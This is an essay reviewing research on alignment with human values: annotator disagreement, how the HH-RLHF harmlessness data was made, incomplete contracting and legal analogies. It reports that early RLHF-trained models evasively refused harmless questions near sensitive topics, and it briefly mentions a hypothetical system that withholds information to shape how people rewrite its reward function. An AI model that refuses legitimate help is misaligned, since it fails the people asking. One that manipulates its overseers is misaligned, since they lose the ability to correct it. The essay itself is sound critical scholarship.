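All three aims require a decision about whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani show how a model can match a whole population and still be wrong about every group within it. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still correctly predict 50% overall, but it would miss each group's true figure by 60 percentage points. Checking smaller groups would reveal the error, but each contains fewer people, so the estimates are less certain.

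*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of annotators affects a model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on the researchers' scale than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black annotators' ratings was similar.

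These differences are real but modest, and people within each group disagreed a good deal among themselves. The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on five versions of the same toxicity ratings:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
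| Take the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority vote. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. The result for averaging supports this conclusion, because averaging also reduces each answer to one rating but lets minority ratings affect it. If three raters give toxicity scores of 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less informative, because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases and the filter would have left few answers to learn from.

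Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean fairer representation. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. Those scores determined which group's ratings were judged to have worked better. If men and women mean different things by "toxic", a judge whose scores happen to match the women's standard will favor the model trained on their ratings. The experiment shows that these choices change a model's behavior, but it can't show whose standard is right.

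Minority ratings can also be mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post and concedes that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. It suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that the scoring models in RLHF may also lose minority judgments.

However well a method handles disagreement among annotators, it can't recover a preference for an answer they never saw. If a model offers them two versions of answer A, annotators who would have preferred B have no way to say so. Ali, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than people's.

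## How practice compares with the theory

Harmlessness is a convenient value for comparing theory with practice, because theorists and practitioners have both worked on it and many models have learned it from the same dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The standard account of preference training assumes that every answer has some degree of harmlessness, which annotators can more or less recognize. On this account, if the trained model behaves badly, something went wrong with the measurement.

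Researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers decide what the word meant. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researchers' reasoning. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

Annotators turned out to reward evasive answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how models trained with RLHF to be harmless refused any question near a sensitive subject. Suppose a parent asks how much children's paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. An annotator could not object to anything in a refusal to discuss medicines, but the refusal wastes time if the child has just emptied the bottle. Anthropic's later method, Constitutional AI, produced models that were less evasive and explained their refusals.

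The history fits two readings. The researchers may have always wanted a model that would help this parent, and realized from the evasive models that they had measured the wrong thing. Or they may have decided what "harmless" should mean only after seeing a version they disliked. The table compares theory and practice in broad terms on this question and four related ones.

| Question | Most alignment theory | Field studies |
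|---|---|---|
| Where do values come from? | People already have them, and the system learns them | People partly work them out while writing rules and labels |
| Whose values are they? | One user's, the annotators', or everyone's combined | Often those of the client, the employer or whoever wrote the instructions |
| How do people settle conflicts? | With weights, votes or an order of priority | Through authority, deadlines and available data |
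| What happens in unforeseen cases? | The system infers what people want, or asks | Someone guesses what others will accept |
| How can anyone tell that the result is right? | Proofs, simulations and agreement with recorded choices | Scores, complaints and colleagues' impressions |

### Do values exist before anyone measures them?

One criticism of alignment theory is that it treats values as already formed and ready to be measured. This criticism applies to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human knows the reward from the start, and to most of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues audited, which used preferences in place of values. It applies less to theorists who want people to negotiate the norms of an AI system's role, because negotiation can produce norms that nobody held before.

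Field evidence supports a modest version of the opposite view, that what a product will treat as good or harmful is often undecided until someone writes the rule or the label. Jaton was present when a research group decided to keep famous people out of its photo dataset. Miceli and colleagues watched annotators in Buenos Aires debate whether an SUV is a car, because the client hadn't told them. Both examples come from direct observation, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. CarCorp's staff also had different ideas of a good lead before they settled on one, though that part of the account comes mostly from later interviews.

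A stronger version of the theory holds that writing rules and labels changes what the people involved value. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The reviewer in Buenos Aires gave up her interpretation when the client corrected her, and the CarCorp analyst came to describe the credit-score proxy as the goal. Both may have changed their minds, or they may have adopted the language of the people who paid them. Some of the inconsistent annotators Ghafouri and colleagues studied may have had no settled view, but others may just have been careless.

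Buyl and colleagues measured how often annotators' judgments of harmlessness went against written principles. They took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, from a project to involve the public in writing a chatbot's constitution. For pairs of answers in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, they asked GPT-4o which answer fitted each principle better. When all the principles that favored one answer over the other favored the same one, the annotators had still chosen the other answer 28.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

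Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary. Nobody had given the annotators these principles, the labels came from many different people, and GPT-4o had to interpret the principles itself, as the researchers acknowledge. The figure shows that 21 plausible principles together don't capture what the crowdworkers meant by "harmless", but it leaves open whether they had a definite meaning in mind.

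McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, offer a view between the two. They reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and define value alignment as an ongoing process of identifying values, operationalizing them and then calibrating the system, which means correcting it when people find mistakes or their values change. Operationalizing a value can reveal that people hadn't expressed or understood it well enough. This predicts episodes like the evasive models and the university chatbot team's discovery that its first criteria for good teaching advice were too generic. But describing them as failures to express or understand a value assumes that there was already something definite to understand.

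An experiment could help show whether practitioners discover existing values or invent new ones. Researchers could ask two groups of annotators what they consider harmful, give each group different guidelines for a month, and then have everyone label new examples without guidelines. If the groups agreed at first but differed afterward, the guidelines would have changed what the annotators consider harmful, or at least their labelling habits. None of the field studies included such a test.

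### Whose values count

Most of the papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed deal with alignment between just two agents, typically a human and a machine. When the papers discuss groups of people, they concentrate on developers and users. But the chatbot's answer to the worried parent also depends on annotators, the staff who instructed them and perhaps a company that built a product on the model, while the toddler, who has the most at stake, takes no part in the process.

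In the field studies, practitioners often follow the values of whoever pays them. Annotators tried to guess what the client wanted, and the fraud-detection team accepted that the customer defines the best metric. Even a group of annotators that seems independent may have been chosen for its views. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT by four criteria, one of which was agreement with its researchers.

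A developer can ask the public instead, as Anthropic did in its "collective constitution" experiment. Caputo objects that the project kept the principles a majority supported and left out minority views. He also thinks models already lean toward majority opinion because they learn from whatever is most common in their training data.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest looking to the law. They argue that legal rules in a democracy ideally come from a process that the public can see and hold to account, while companies write alignment policies with little outside scrutiny. An AI system could follow the rules that would apply to a person in its place, such as the rule against making fraudulent claims when marketing a product.

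This gives a model's rules a better source, but Kolt and colleagues describe the law as only a lower bound. No law forbids the training chatbot that a young Black woman found patronizing. The rules also have to come from a particular country. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. The foreign researcher in South Korea ran into this problem while labeling data, and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful.

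### How conflicts end

A theorist can represent a conflict between values with weights or put it to a vote. Caputo would add higher-order principles for choosing between a model's other principles. He takes the idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but less so, or not at all, when serious constitutional rights are at stake. OpenAI's chain of command already ranks rules and instructions, but by who may change them rather than by whose rights they protect.

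Most of the conflicts in the field studies ended without such a principle. The fraud team gave in to the commercial side, and the team that wanted to prioritize lighting in high-crime areas left its request in a backlog and never set a weight.

Labels can reflect priorities that nobody has stated. Buyl and colleagues found that their principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and a second safety dataset. They then used a method similar to chess ratings to estimate which principles tended to win, though none won every time. In the harmlessness data, annotators sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and least with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

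Buyl and colleagues find the low rank of free speech alarming because free speech is a fundamental right under a treaty with 173 parties. But the annotators were comparing answers for harmlessness, so they had little reason to reward free speech. The ranking matters more when a developer uses the data to train a general assistant, because the developer then adopts priorities that suited one exercise and aren't written down anywhere.

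### Incomplete contracts

Nobody can write instructions for every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that economists and lawyers have long studied this problem as incomplete contracting. When one person hires another, the ideal contract would specify the pay for every action in every possible circumstance, but real contracts never do. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday. The contract leaves out exceptions that both sides take for granted, such as that the buyer won't pay for rotten peas and the farmer won't have to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

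A reward function has the same kinds of gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and working out more cases takes time and money. They can't get a system to learn some of the things they care about. Sometimes they prefer to wait until they know more, or expect someone else to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore see a wrong reward function as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than a sign of bad engineering.

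Human contracts usually work anyway, the paper explains, because courts, customs and conscience in effect add the terms that were left out. Its example is a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it loses no points for breaking it. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she would feel guilty.

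Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot needs some way to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that against those actions. A fixed rule such as "never break anything" wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker may rightly ignore the vase. But breaking it could still be wrong if the patients consider it sacred. On this account, the worker's preference for walking around the vase is partly a result of norms, so a researcher who starts from preferences misses the norms that helped shape them.

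The argument predicts that practitioners will have discretion, and the field studies contain examples of several of the reasons it gives. FanBase, the chat platform, had no rule on misinformation when false election claims spread. Facebook's moderators couldn't see the history between two people, so a rule on bullying couldn't refer to it. Meta told annotators to put harmlessness first in problematic cases but left them to judge which cases were problematic. These examples support the argument only weakly, because almost any theory of work would predict some discretion.

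The argument predicts, more specifically, that people who share norms will fill the gaps alike and people who don't will fill them differently. Facebook's "feel bad" standard broke down in this way when the company hired moderators in India.

In deciding to spare the vase, the worker thinks about the people who can punish her, which suggests that their norms will prevail. At a labeling firm, those people are mainly the client and the managers, so we would expect annotators to fill gaps in their instructions with what the client wants, as they did in Buenos Aires. At work, then, "shared norms" often means the expectations of whoever controls the pay rather than the values of a whole society. Conscience can still outweigh those expectations, as it seems to have done for the engineer who saw videos of garment workers and whose team let the client's project lapse.

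Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A boss who lacks information may have only formal authority. This description fits the clients of the Australian practitioners whom Orr and Davis interviewed.

When a job is only partly measurable, rewarding the measurable part can lead people to neglect the rest. Teachers paid by their students' test scores, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. This economic result also suggests that companies could help the responsible AI staff who struggled to define a fairness metric by making promotions depend less on the numbers they already have.

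All this evidence concerns people filling gaps for other people, the case the economists started with, so it doesn't show that a machine can do the same. Today's language models are trained on so much writing about human life that they would presumably infer that the vase shouldn't be broken. But their developers would still have to decide whose disapproval should count when communities disagree.

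### Judges and precedents

Caputo compares a model to a judge. Both use a large stock of past material to decide new cases and need some way to choose when that material supports several answers. In an example he borrows from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a judge can't tell from the word "vehicle" alone whether the rule covers a child's toy car. Decided cases gradually settle what the word means. An instruction to be "just" or "harmless" leaves a model even more to interpret.

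Legal theorists disagree about what should guide the choice. Dworkin's judge looks for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers analogies with settled cases, partly because people can agree on a result without agreeing on the reason. For example, a panel might agree that the chatbot should tell the parent the dangerous dose and how to get emergency help, even if some members think parents have a right to know and others only want to save time.

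Sunstein distrusts broad principles because they can justify too much. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), for example, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes appealed to the general public welfare to conclude that a state could sterilize people against their will. But Sunstein later conceded that analogies need principles too. The parent's question resembles both a question about poisons and something printed on the medicine's label. To settle how the model should answer, someone has to judge which resemblance matters.

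Caputo therefore proposes combining the two approaches. Members of the public would choose principles, decide sample cases under each and give their reasons. Developers would then use the decisions to teach a model what the principles mean. The decisions would be more informative than the word "harmless" alone. He acknowledges that only experiments can show whether the combined approach improves alignment.

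If Caputo is right, people who apply vague rules should come to rely on earlier decisions, as Facebook's policy staff did in the meetings that Kettemann observed. But annotators normally record only a choice, whereas judges usually publish their reasons and a higher court can reverse their decisions. FanBase's new analysts couldn't look up the conversations in which colleagues had worked out what to do. Buyl and colleagues add that courts develop the law slowly, one case at a time, while a model can repeat a doubtful choice in millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

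### Knowing whether the result is right

McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers mostly evaluate value alignment with simulations or theoretical proofs, and usually invent their own test scenarios, which makes methods hard to compare. In one simulation, an agent learns to throw a bag of rubbish toward a bin and not into another agent's path. A simulation like this can show that a method works only in cases where everyone agrees on the right answer. The reviewers also found little work on calibration, although by their definition alignment can't last without it.

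Their review is limited because one person did all the coding and the search ended in November 2023. The full reading also left out papers on AI governance and papers about a single value, so the review would have missed most research on fairness alone, where tests with real products are probably more common.

Practitioners can watch real users, but they often lack an agreed standard, as the company that measured groundedness without a threshold did.

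Buyl and colleagues tested whether models trained on harmlessness data reflected the annotators' priorities. They ranked the 21 principles by how strongly the annotators and each model favored them. Two scoring models fitted to the data ordered about 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. The researchers then used these scoring models to train two small language models, which ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from the annotators, compared with 69% and 39% before training. Training therefore hadn't brought either language model measurably closer to the annotators.

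This would be a serious failure if the test measured the models' priorities well, but it may not have. The researchers asked each model to pick the better of two answers, and one model went against unanimous principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. That model may have been bad at comparing answers. Current models are far more capable, so the results are weak evidence about them. The method is still useful for testing whether a model treats an answer as harmful for the same reasons as the people who supplied the labels, which a count of harmful answers doesn't measure.

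### What theorists can reply

A theorist can object that describing practice doesn't show what anyone ought to do. Annotators who defer to a client may be making a mistake, and a good theory should give grounds for saying so. Kolt and colleagues, like Gabriel, separate the question of which values an AI system should follow from how to build them in. Field studies of current habits can't establish which values a system should follow.

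This is correct, but alignment methods also depend on factual assumptions that field studies can check. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, which calls its approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as developers can supply enough feedback. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it depends heavily on the feedback. If annotators are guessing what a client wants, more of their choices will teach a model the client's wishes more precisely.

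Some theory concerns systems much more capable than those in the field studies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a system that expects people to rewrite its reward function and withholds information to influence how they do it. Interviews with moderators or credit analysts provide no evidence about how to prevent that. Theorists who work on such systems can reasonably ignore much of the interview and field research, as long as they claim only to prevent catastrophes and not to align the systems with human values.

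The field studies are also a poor sample of AI development, since most concern moderation, credit, image labeling or fairness rather than the training of frontier models. Buyl and colleagues come closer to studying that training, but they examined a company's old data and not its staff. Some findings should still apply to frontier models, because no laboratory can foresee every request or observe a user's true purpose, so its instructions will have gaps. Findings that depend on low pay, outside vendors or missing records may not apply where well-paid specialists or other models do the labeling.

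### What each side could use from the other

Theorists could include the workplace in their models. A label is evidence of what an annotator thinks, but also of what she expects her employer to accept. To separate the two, researchers could ask the same people which answer they consider less harmful and which one they think the client would choose. A large difference would mean that the usual scoring model is learning the wrong thing. Theorists could also study people who don't yet know what they want and work it out as they go, as the Anthropic researchers may have done with harmlessness.

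Practitioners could record the reasons for hard decisions where the next person can find them, as lawyers do. A contract can also specify who decides cases that its terms don't cover, and annotation guidelines could do the same.

The work by Buyl and colleagues suggests spending the extra effort on comparisons where principles conflict. If these make up 15% to 20% of comparisons, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains 1,500 to 2,000 of them. A panel that spent five minutes on each would need about 125 to 167 hours, which a large developer could easily staff. The panel should also check a random sample of the remaining pairs, because the model that sorts them may miss some conflicts.
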